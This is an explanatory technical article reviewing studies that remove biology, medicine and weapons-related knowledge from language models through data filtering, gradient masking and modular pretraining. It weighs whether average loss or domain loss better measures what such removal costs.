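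The researchers removed biology in three ways, including a weak filter and a strict one. The weak filter dropped only the articles labeled as biology. The strict filter also dropped articles on adjacent subjects, because they are likely to contain some biology.

Selective gradient masking keeps all the text but controls where the network stores what it learns. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden neurons for biology. When the model trained on a biology article, they discarded every parameter update outside the reserved part. On a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. The remaining articles updated the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

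Curves fitted to the losses of unfiltered models of four sizes convert loss into compute, with a separate curve for each kind of test text. The table gives the compute penalties. A penalty of 95% means an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with 5% of the compute.

| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Adjacent subjects | 7% | 67% | 38% |
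| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The paper gives the penalty for masking on general knowledge as 5% in some places and 6% in others.

The weak filter mainly worsened the model's predictions of biology text, as the researchers intended. The model also got worse at predicting text on adjacent subjects, even though it had trained on slightly more of that text than the unfiltered model had. Biology articles evidently contain information that helps predict text about medicine, chemistry or the environment.

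By these figures, the strict filter was a poor tradeoff. It also removed the adjacent subjects, which raised the biology penalty by only one percentage point. Percentages this close to 100 understate differences, so slowdowns are a clearer measure. Biology went from 20 to 25 times slower, and the adjacent subjects went from 1.1 to 3 times slower.

Masking slowed the learning of biology about 100-fold and of adjacent subjects only 1.6-fold. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the masked model learned some chemistry and medicine from articles that the strict filter had removed, but learned less biology from them than the weakly filtered model did. Masking also made predictions on general knowledge slightly worse.

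These penalties compare the masked model with a separate unfiltered model, not with itself before the deletion. Before the researchers deleted the reserved part, the masked model's biology penalty was already 85%, because only a small part of the network had been allowed to learn biology. If loss follows the usual power law, more than a third of the rise in biology loss was already present before the deletion. A looser version of the method learned biology much better, with a penalty of 30% before the deletion and 88% after it.

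A repeat of the experiment used military articles as the target and history, biography and transportation as the adjacent subjects. The trade-offs closely resembled those for biology.

### Where the freed training budget goes

The negative penalties mean that the filtered models predicted general text better than the unfiltered one. Shilov and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on other articles in place of the biology ones. An unfiltered model would need 10% more compute to match the weakly filtered model on general knowledge.

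That gain is larger than expected from the extra training alone. Dropping 3.7% of the tokens allows only 3.8% more training on the rest, which should give a penalty of about −4%. The model may also have stored general knowledge in parameters that biology would otherwise have occupied. Error in the fitted curve could also explain the difference, because a tiny difference in loss converts into a noticeable difference in compute. The paper attributes the gain to the extra general text and doesn't test these alternatives.

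When loss improves on most of the corpus, the average can hide considerable damage elsewhere. Shilov and colleagues plot their raw losses but don't list them, so the following calculation uses hypothetical increases derived from their penalties. It assumes that the unfiltered model has a loss of 3 bits per token on every subject, that loss follows a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.10, and that adjacent subjects make up 5% of the tokens. It treats the remaining text as general knowledge. The entries are loss increases in bits per token.

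| Text | Share of tokens | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.7% | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.75 |
| Adjacent subjects | 5% (assumed) | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Everything else | 91.3% | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Whole corpus | 100% | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

Under the weak filter, worse predictions on biology would by themselves add 0.039 bits to the average loss. Better predictions on everything else cancel about two thirds of that. The remaining increase of 0.014 bits is equivalent to training with 4.5% less compute, while the increase on biology alone is equivalent to training with 95% less. If the improvement on other text had been equivalent to 16% more compute instead of 10%, the average loss would not have risen.

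Average loss is also a misleading way to rank the methods. Masking increases it by far the most, mainly because it removed biology most thoroughly. Someone who chose the method with the smallest increase would tend to choose the one that removed the least biology.

The choice of replacement text also seems to matter. In the final phase of training, one of the filters that O'Brien and colleagues used against text on biological threats dropped every document that the keyword list flagged. Another put back documents that the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text roughly constant. Accuracy on MMLU was 44.9% without filtering, 43.2% with the keyword list alone and 44.8% with the classifier. Chance differences between training runs could explain some of this, but we would expect this pattern if the keyword list had removed useful science.

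### Whether the higher loss reflects missing knowledge

Deleting part of a network can make it assign unreasonably low probabilities to some tokens, which inflates the loss. To correct for this, Shilov and colleagues trained one number for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, which raises or lowers that token's score by the same amount in every context. They chose the numbers to minimize the biology loss plus 100 times the loss on other text, so the correction could not lower the biology loss much by raising the loss on other text.

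After this calibration, a model might give "enzyme" a sensible frequency overall but still fail to predict which sentences call for it. The correction therefore fixes an easily repaired kind of damage without restoring most of the missing knowledge. The researchers applied it to every model, including the filtered ones, so that no method benefited from a crude error in word frequencies.

A plot of the losses on individual tokens of the biology test shows that the masked model had more tokens with moderately high losses than the filtered models did, but no surge of extreme ones. This is good evidence that its high average loss reflects broad damage rather than a few tokens with enormous losses. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because calibration had already reduced the most extreme losses.

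The researchers also tested how quickly each model relearned biology. They trained it further on a mixture that was half biology and counted the biology tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's original biology loss. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and masked models each needed 92 million. The training corpus contains only about 137 million biology tokens, so these models needed roughly two thirds as much biology as they had missed. A fully trained model edited with RMU, which scrambles activations on the target text, needed only 13 million.

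### Medicine removed from educational web pages

Filtering whole documents is imprecise, since a page about gardening may have one paragraph on treating a wasp sting. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared removing documents with removing individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu. They targeted medicine for removal, and used biology as the adjacent domain and papers in philosophy and the fields covered by arXiv as unrelated text.

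The document classifier flagged 18% of the pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical, and 77% of all pages contained at least one medical token. Filtering by document therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and leaves a lot of medical text in.

The experiments used two kinds of token filter. One keeps medical tokens in the input as context but never trains the model to predict them. The other, token removal, also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder.

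For the largest models, removing tokens slowed learning on medicine more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. A 30-fold slowdown is a compute penalty of 97%, close to the result of filtering biology articles out of Wikipedia. In models with 521 million parameters, the researchers varied the share of tokens they removed from 3% to 50%. At the same medical loss, removing tokens consistently gave a lower loss on biology than removing documents, so it did less unintended harm.

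The 7,000-fold estimate depends on extending the baseline's curve to very small compute budgets. With compute-optimal training, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used about 900 times as much as the smallest. An unfiltered model with a seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would therefore be smaller than any in this range, whereas the 30-fold figure falls well inside it.

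The test text also contributed to the size of the effect. Rathi and Radford started with articles from PubMed, an archive of medical research, and left out the tokens that weren't medical. Their medical loss is therefore averaged over much purer domain text than the biology loss in the Wikipedia experiment, which was averaged over complete articles.

The researchers then trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance. On medical subjects in MMLU, the models with token filtering did worse than the model with document filtering. Biology scores fell slightly after token filtering, and scores on other subjects didn't change noticeably. The researchers couldn't have seen these effects in smaller models, because those answered the medical questions poorly even without filtering.

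In another test, the models answered health questions that people commonly search for, and Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, judged the answers. According to the paper's text, answers after token filtering were 10 times less correct than the unfiltered model's and 4 times less relevant and coherent, but the chart's caption gives factors of up to 20 for correctness and 3 for relevance and coherence. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, then kept repeating the word "bacteria". Document filtering did less harm, and answers to ordinary, non-medical requests were about as good as the unfiltered model's.

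A linear classifier could separate medical from non-medical tokens using the internal states of models trained without medical text almost as well as it could using those of unfiltered models, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Filtering made it considerably harder to tell neurology from infectious disease. It therefore weakened distinctions within medicine more than the distinction between medical and non-medical text. Suppressing the inference that a passage is medical would instead weaken the distinction between medical and non-medical text.

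Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more non-medical questions. The model trained with document filtering refused non-medical questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that token filtering makes medical words unfamiliar to the model, so it only has to learn to refuse when it sees unfamiliar words.

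### Why the gap grows with scale

The slowdown was greater for larger models because they gained less from scale on medicine when they had trained on filtered text. Suppose the medical loss of unfiltered models is a × C^−α, where C is training compute, and that of filtered models is b × C^−γ. The compute a filtered model uses, divided by what an unfiltered model needs for the same loss, is:

slowdown = (b / a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − γ/α)

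If the two exponents are equal, the slowdown from filtering is the same at every scale. Rathi and Radford found a smaller exponent for the filtered models, so the slowdown grows with C. If γ were half of α, for example, a hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the slowdown by 10. The filtered models would still improve on medicine, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed the pattern on other subjects and in larger models. The researchers trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, and treated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as removable domains. Text from these four domains totaled only 1% as much as the other text. For the 800-million-parameter model, the training data included about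 40 million tokens from each domain and 16 billion tokens of other text.

As models got larger, the gap in loss between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed domains but stayed small on the retained text. Roland and colleagues tentatively suggest that small models are still learning grammar and common phrasing, which they can pick up from any text, so removing one subject raises their loss only slightly, even on that subject. Larger models, they suggest, have already learned most of what carries over between subjects, so more of their improvement on virology comes from learning virology itself, which a filtered model can't do.

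When domains are similar, much of what a model learns from one carries over to another. The same researchers tested this by training models with 26 million parameters on simple children's stories, leaving out some topics. Models trained without stories about a deadline or time limit still predicted those stories as well as an unfiltered model trained with 65% of the compute. Stories about deadlines share most of their words and plots with other stories.

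The filtered models with 800 million parameters had a penalty of about 1% on general text, without the improvement seen on Wikipedia. The filter removed so little text that it could free hardly any of the training budget. If removing the four domains raised the loss on them by a hypothetical 1 bit per token, the average loss over the whole corpus would rise by about 0.01 bits. Removing only virology would raise it by about 0.0025 bits.

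Roland and colleagues also tested a relative of selective gradient masking that gives each domain its own small, removable module. Its results were close to those of filtering at every size, and one training run could produce a model with any combination of the four domains. Removing a module increased loss mainly on a small number of specialized tokens. The increase was broader in the masking experiment on Wikipedia, but the two results are compatible because loss can rise moderately on many technical terms while most tokens in an article are unaffected.

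The researchers tested scaling only up to 5 billion parameters, and they trained only one model per method at 2 billion parameters and above. They measured prediction loss, not performance on practical tasks. Anthropic, one of the organizations involved, says in its summary of the work, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, that it has not used the method in any production model.

Filtering could also become less effective at larger scales. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from examples in a prompt. The domain loss would then rise less after filtering than expected from the trend in smaller models.

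### Text that escapes the filter

When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their token labels at random, even a small increase in the labeling error rate made filtering much less effective. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training.

Roland and colleagues tested a more drastic case in which half of the training data had no labels. The filter missed unlabeled text from the forbidden domains, so the filtered models did as well on those domains as an unfiltered model trained with 85% of the compute. Models with separate modules did only as well as one trained with 60%. The labeled half had taught the modules to specialize, and the researchers think much of what the models learned from the unlabeled half then went into the same modules.

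Shilov and colleagues measured this absorption in models trained on English and Spanish children's stories, with Spanish as the concept to remove. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After the researchers deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Larger models leaked less, but the largest had only 64 million parameters, and Spanish is easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology.

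A filter that misses some of a domain's text makes it harder to estimate how much that text helps a model. If the filter leaves a fifth of medical text in place, the rise in medical loss reflects only the removal of the other four fifths. Removing all the medical text could raise the loss far more, because models tend to learn the most from the first examples of an unfamiliar subject.

### Weapons knowledge and exam scores

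Two studies filtered out text closer to what developers want to suppress, but they tested knowledge of it with exam questions instead of measuring domain loss. The table gives some of the accuracy scores, in percent, that O'Brien and colleagues report for their 6.9-billion-parameter models. For both filtered models, the filter used the keyword list in the main phase of training. The filter for the model in the last column added a classifier in the final phase.

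| Test | No filter | Keyword list only | Classifier added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, options scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (likely next events) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

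Guessing would score 25% on WMDP. The multiple-choice row leaves out 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly without seeing the question. On the remaining questions, filtering removed 42% to 50% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. When the models could not compare the options and had to judge each answer by its probability, the filtered models scored close to chance.

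The general scores changed little, except for a 7-point rise on LAMBADA. This is poor evidence that filtering improves language skills, because LAMBADA scores are sensitive to small changes in training. Two of the models also gained 8 to 10 points on it after some extra training on multiple-choice questions.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed facts but left most of the ability to read about the subject. But the missing facts were hard to restore by training. When the researchers trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, the filtered models resisted this training better than models with safeguards added after training.

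In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored each training document with a classifier and removed those above a threshold. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so that other documents replaced the removed ones and it stayed the same size as the unfiltered dataset.

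Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because the drop removes a third of the model's margin over guessing. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

Scores did not drop significantly on MMLU or on its chemistry and biology questions, the adjacent subjects most at risk from an overly strict filter. Mathematics scores were noisier, and they rose and fell as the filter's threshold changed. Perplexity on prose and computer code did not change significantly either.

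## When higher loss means lost ability

The filtering studies measured damage partly by prediction loss and partly by exam scores, and there is no general way to convert one into the other. Loss depends on the exact probability a model gives to each token. Success at a task usually depends on something coarser, such as which answer has the highest probability or whether the model completes 50 steps without a mistake. A model can therefore fail a task after a small rise in loss or still succeed after a large one.

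### One answer

Suppose a model answers two-option questions by picking the more probable option. The table shows the effects of three possible changes.

| Probability of the right answer | Loss increase (bits) | Answer before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.06 | right, then wrong |
| 0.999 → 0.6 | 0.74 | right both times |
| 0.4 → 0.1 | 2 | wrong both times |

Only the smallest loss increase changes the answer. A test score falls only when the probability of a right answer drops below the threshold, so changes that stay on one side of the threshold don't affect the score, however large they are.

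If the model instead picks its answer at random according to the probabilities, the first change hardly matters, because accuracy on that question falls only from 51% to 49%. The second change raises the error rate from 0.1% to 40%. The same increase in prediction loss can therefore mean a different loss of ability, depending on how the developer has the model choose its answers.

Loss also depends on wording. If a text uses "physician" and removing a concept shifts half of that word's probability to "doctor", the loss on that word rises by 1 bit, even though either word would be fine in most answers.

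### Many steps

Small increases in loss compound when a task has many necessary steps. If each of 50 steps independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 61% of the time. At 97% per step, it succeeds 22% of the time. The loss on each correct step rises by only 0.03 bits, but over 50 steps this adds up to about 1.5 bits, which corresponds to the fall from 61% to 22%. The chance of success depends on this total, which the average loss divides by the number of tokens.

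The essay *How scaling changes model behavior*, from the newsletter Interconnects, compares this to making computer chips. If a chip takes 1,000 manufacturing steps, raising the reliability of each step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the share of usable chips from 36.8% to about 90%. For a language model, the same change in reliability is a difference in loss of 0.0013 bits per step.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the length of task a model can complete. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 97% accuracy, that length falls to about 23 steps. The calculation assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, but it varied in the paper's experiments.

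Real models can do worse than the formula predicts. *h1* (2025) tested a model on chains of school mathematics problems. Before training, its accuracy on single problems was 82.79%, which would give 47% on chains of four if the problems were independent. Training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.70% to 15.55%, still far below 47%. The paper concludes that long chains require abilities that accuracy on single problems doesn't measure.

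*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most tokens in an answer are nearly certain given the words before them, and that models often correct themselves. It proposes that success depends mainly on a small number of key tokens. If a 1,000-token answer has ten of these, and the model's accuracy on each falls from 99% to 90%, the chance of getting all ten right falls from 90% to 35%, while the average loss over the answer rises by only 0.0014 bits per token.

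### Key tokens in long texts

The best evidence that averaging can hide decisive tokens comes from work on long texts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity on short texts predicts performance on short tasks well, but the relationship is much weaker for long ones. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (ICLR 2025), Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced this weaker relationship to which tokens perplexity is averaged over.

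They began with LongEval, a test in which a model has to find one line in a very long list and report the number it contains. Most of the expected answer is a stock phrase that repeats the question, and only the number depends on the list. For two models and a range of prompt lengths, accuracy was closely related to perplexity on the number but had almost no relation to perplexity on the rest of the answer.

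Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues used a large model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, to find the tokens that matter. The model predicted each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counted as "key" if the full text made it more than 7.4 times as likely and raised its probability above 13.5%. The second condition excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full text. On LongEval, where the right answers are known, a version of these two criteria identified the answer tokens with 98.2% accuracy.

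The researchers then measured various models' perplexity on 50 government reports and compared it with the models' scores on three tests of long-text ability. If perplexity were a good measure of this ability, models with lower perplexity would score higher, and the correlation would be close to −1.

| Tokens included in the perplexity | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with equal weight | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
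| All, with more weight on those that benefit from distant text | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Key tokens only | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

Fewer than 10% of the tokens in such reports depend heavily on distant text, so the average mostly reflects the rest. Key-token perplexity is in effect a domain loss whose domain is the tokens where distant text helps. A separate model selects these tokens, which avoids choosing them after seeing the results. When the researchers let each model select its own key tokens, the measure no longer distinguished good models from bad ones.

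A training experiment provides stronger evidence than correlations alone. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned models on long texts with a loss that gives more weight to tokens that distant context helps predict. After 200 steps, LongEval accuracy was 2 to 22 percentage points higher than with the ordinary loss, depending on the model and training setup.

Tokens decisive for one ability may not be decisive for another. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested key-token perplexity on written-out reasoning that was short enough for distant text to matter little. Two versions of the measure reached rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

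### When typical tokens matter more

In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) found cases where typical tokens matter more than rare, difficult ones. They compared average loss ("mean CE") with the median, which reflects typical tokens, and the 95th percentile, which reflects the worst-predicted ones.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 120 invented facts and tested it on new phrasings of the questions. Between the fourth and twelfth passes through the data, the average loss on the correct answers rose from 0.31 to 0.50 bits per token, but accuracy fell only from 88% to 85%. The median loss stayed close to zero. Over all 12 passes, the failure rate correlated more strongly with the median loss (0.84) than with the average loss (0.27).

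The tail had grown partly because of how some questions were formatted. Most of the 20 highest losses came from fill-in-the-blank questions, where the model tended to predict a question mark instead of the missing name. It could still answer questions about the same facts when they were phrased differently.

The average was still a better guide than the median to when to stop training. It was lowest after the fourth pass, when accuracy was at or near its peak, whereas the median was lowest after the twelfth.

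The other main experiment used distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a "teacher". Both models had about 34 million parameters and trained on simple children's stories. Some students learned only from the teacher's 40, 15 or 5 most likely tokens at each position, so they got no guidance about the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated 200 story continuations from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the losses in bits per token.

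| Model | Average loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2.08 | 0.88 | 8.04 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 2.15 | 0.91 | 8.27 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 2.19 | 0.89 | 8.48 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 2.26 | 0.86 | 9.19 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 2.46 | 0.76 | 11.28 | 2.06 |

The student with the worst average loss wrote the best-rated stories. Its lead over the student that learned from all tokens was statistically significant, but its lead over the teacher was not. Across 15 checkpoints of the teacher and students, the rank correlation with the ratings was −0.91 for median loss and −0.19 for average loss.

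This result depends on the task. A model that writes a story can avoid words it predicts badly, and the raters' model receives only the words in the story. A model that had lost all its medical vocabulary might still write excellent stories about a missing puppy. Guo and colleagues recommend using average loss when rare tokens or accurate probabilities matter.

Percentiles over a whole corpus would be even worse than the average at detecting the removal of a rare concept. If the domain makes up 0.1% of the tokens, the new median can't exceed the old 50.1st percentile, however much the domain's loss rises. Percentiles are more useful inside the domain, where they can help distinguish broad damage from a few enormous losses.

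### Confident errors

A model can also make a definite mistake that barely affects its average loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for copying a string of zeros and ones. The proof covers transformers that use common position encodings and always output the most likely token.

Suppose such a model confidently copies a particular string at any length. Once the string is long enough, flipping one bit of the input hardly changes the model's predictions, so the model writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. The loss on that bit may be large, but it adds little to the average over a long string. If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, its average loss on the altered string approaches zero as the length grows. The researchers saw the same trend in a small transformer and, with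 more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

The problem isn't only averaging. Veličković and colleagues also consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions with the same confidence c every time and is right on a share a of them. Its average loss is:

loss = −a log₂ c − (1 − a) log₂(1 − c)

A model that is right 90% of the time has a loss of 0.80 bits if its confidence is 60%, and 1.00 bits if its confidence is 99.9%. A model that is right only 85% of the time has a loss of 0.61 bits if its confidence is 85%. Anyone choosing by loss would therefore pick the least accurate model.

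How often higher loss means lost ability depends on how familiar the text is. Researchers trained a transformer to report whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, using strings of up to 16 bits, and saved it every 100 steps. On new strings of familiar lengths, the correlation between loss and score was −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the checkpoint with the best score had one of the highest losses.

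Text from a removed domain is unfamiliar to a model that never trained on it, so part of the rise in domain loss may come from misplaced confidence. Shilov and colleagues corrected their biology losses for word frequencies, but this addresses only one form of misplaced confidence.

### Which loss predicts test scores better

Despite these failures, loss often predicts test scores well. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, used loss on web text to predict the error rate averaged over 17 tasks. They fitted the curve

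average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

to small models, where L is the loss and the other symbols are constants. For three models with 6.9 billion parameters, each with different training data, the predictions of the average error were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of its true value. Predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, the test of likely next events, they were off by 26% to 82%.

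Two other studies also support average loss as a guide to overall ability. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes and training strategies fell on a single curve relating benchmark results to loss. For tests too hard for small models, the paper replaced accuracy with the loss on the correct answer, so part of this result compares one loss with another. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that every method that lowered loss also raised average accuracy, but the model with the lowest loss came second in accuracy. At the scale studied, a difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only 1 or 2 percentage points of accuracy.

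Loss on text about a subject generally predicts a model's ability in that subject better than average loss does. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared models' scores in knowledge, coding and mathematics with their loss on text from the same area. The correlation was between −0.9 and −1 for each coding test. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) repeated the comparison on unseen code and found a logarithmic relationship instead of a straight line. If so, the same rise in loss lowers scores more at some levels of loss than at others.

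*SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison of domain loss and ordinary loss as predictors of benchmark scores. The researchers extracted the concepts behind 16 benchmarks in six domains, found related web text, and had a language model rewrite it into new passages and worked questions. They trained three models with different designs and data. Loss on the new domain text predicted the models' scores well, while ordinary loss, measured on held-out text like their training data, did not, even when the researchers gave informative tokens extra weight. When they changed the training data halfway through another run, the ordinary loss jumped but the relationship between domain loss and scores held steady.

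The choice of domain text greatly affected how well loss predicted open models' scores on knowledge tests. Typical errors were about 2.6 percentage points with the full method, 4.8 with the retrieved web text alone, and 8.5 with the benchmark questions and answers themselves. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their text still derives from the benchmarks whose scores it is used to predict. The comparison also used held-out training text rather than one fixed broad corpus, so it is only indirect evidence against using average loss over such a corpus.

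Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, chose a mix of training data to lower both the loss on its sources and the loss on examples from the target tasks. The resulting models did better on average across those tasks than models trained on mixes from earlier methods. The researchers also searched for the mix in a new way, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the task examples.

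Even domain loss works best for comparing versions of the same model. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) studied four customers' tasks. Among versions of a model that differed only in learning rate and batch size, those with lower loss on a task tended to perform it better, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. Across nine unmodified models from two families, the correlation was only −0.35. On some tasks, Llama models had lower losses than Qwen models of similar size but performed worse.

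Comparing a model before and after an edit is closer to the first of these situations, but it differs in one way. In ordinary training, most subjects improve together, so average loss can stand in for loss on each one, whereas removing a concept deliberately breaks that link. The story experiment shows that average loss can stop being informative when the kind of training changes. It had a correlation of −0.98 with the ratings across 18 checkpoints from ordinary training runs, but became almost useless once the training method changed the loss on typical and rare tokens in opposite directions. None of these studies tested whether its fitted relationship still holds after a concept is removed.

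Loss also does not reliably predict how well a model will perform after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found pairs of models in which the one with lower loss did worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that lower loss did not reliably improve results in chemistry, and suggests testing models on a small sample of the target task.

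### What each loss can establish

If no token's loss has fallen, a small rise in average loss limits how many tokens can have a much higher loss. For example, if the average rises by 0.001 bits per token, loss can have risen by 1 bit or more on at most one token in a thousand. But it could have risen by 0.06 bits on up to 17 in a thousand, and a rise of that size is enough to reverse a choice between two nearly equal options. These limits don't hold if loss has fallen on some of the text, as it did for the models trained without biology.

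A large rise in domain loss means the model now predicts that kind of text worse, but it doesn't show which ability was lost. A rise of half a bit per token could come from lost knowledge of drug interactions or of a citation style. Measuring loss only on the answers to questions narrows this down. If the loss on complete correct answers averages 1 bit, a model that samples from its probabilities will give those exact answers at least half the time on average, and other correct wordings can only add to its score. A high loss doesn't guarantee failure, since the model may answer correctly in different words.

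Direct tests can also miss a partial loss of ability. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.999 to 0.6, a multiple-choice score stays the same, although a further fall of just over 0.1 would make the model get the question wrong. Domain loss can reveal this kind of decline before any score changes.

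## Which loss should count as the cost of suppression

A developer who has measured both the average loss and the domain loss still has to decide which to report as the cost of a removal. That choice depends partly on whose uses of the model matter, so more precise measurements can't settle it.

### The case for the average

The most obvious reason to use average loss is that developers pay for computing power to lower it during training. A rise in average loss after a concept is removed therefore measures how much of that improvement the removal undoes.

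This describes only the first stage of training. Developers first train a chatbot to predict text and then train it further to give good responses, for example by having another model grade its answers (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025). Even the first stage has no single natural average, because developers choose the mix of text. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixes of web topics, then used the results to predict the best mix for each of two tests. Science and technology makes up 4.1% of their web corpus. It made up 26.3% of the predicted best mix for MMLU, the exam covering many subjects, but only 2.3% of the one for HellaSwag, the test of likely next events. Sports and fitness made up 0.1% of the MMLU mix and 12.3% of the HellaSwag mix. Training on each mix minimizes a different average loss.

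The average loss also covers every use of the model represented in the corpus. An evaluator who tests only medicine will miss unexpected damage to poetry or Portuguese, but any such damage raises the average at least slightly. Branwen applies the same idea to an extreme case in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, arguing that if a model could predict every piece of text as well as a person can, it could replace people in any job that consists of writing text.

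Average loss weights each use of a model by its share of the test text. Held and colleagues criticize aggregate test sets for obscuring differences between groups. They compare the gains from larger models to economic growth, which can benefit some people much more than others. A web corpus may also contain very little text like the private letters, company records and unfinished code that people give a chatbot.

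The best argument for the average is that nobody can inflate it by choosing a narrow domain. When the removed concept was a person's gender, domain loss rose by 0.002 bits or 1 bit per token depending on where the domain's boundary was drawn, while the increase in average loss stayed the same. For any removal, a determined critic can probably find a handful of tokens that became much harder to predict, but singling them out doesn't change the average.

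### The dilution objection

An evaluator can still make the average increase in loss smaller by adding text to the test set that the removal doesn't affect, such as sports reports. But adding this text doesn't change the answers a hospital gets from a model with damaged medical knowledge. The cost of suppressing medical knowledge probably shouldn't depend on how much sports writing the test set contains.

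If evaluators fixed the corpus in advance, developers could not deliberately dilute the average, but someone would still have to choose the corpus. Two developers who choose honestly, one using ordinary web pages and the other educational ones, could report costs that differ almost fourfold for the same removal.

Reporting the total instead of the average avoids this problem, because unaffected text adds nothing to the total. A total is most informative when it covers actual use. According to Chatterji and colleagues, people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. A topic that made up only 0.1% of those messages would have come up 2.6 million times a day. Its share is small because people ask about so many other things, but those other messages don't reduce the harm to people who get a bad answer on this topic.

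### The case for domain loss

People use an ability for particular tasks. Someone who asks whether two drugs are safe together will get a worse answer if the model has lost its knowledge of pharmacology, even if it still writes poetry as well as before. The question is entirely about pharmacology, so the full increase in loss on that domain applies.

The share of conversations about a topic also varies between people and over time. A pharmacist might ask about drugs in most conversations and a novelist in almost none. Anthropic (2026), in its June report on how people use Claude, found that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Removing Claude's knowledge of tax law would therefore have raised its average loss per conversation about eight times as much that day as on an average day in May.

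Held and colleagues add that for large models, small differences in loss can mean large differences in usefulness, so they compare losses as ratios. An increase of 0.3 bits is a 10% rise from a loss of 3.0 bits but a 60% rise from a loss of 0.5 bits.

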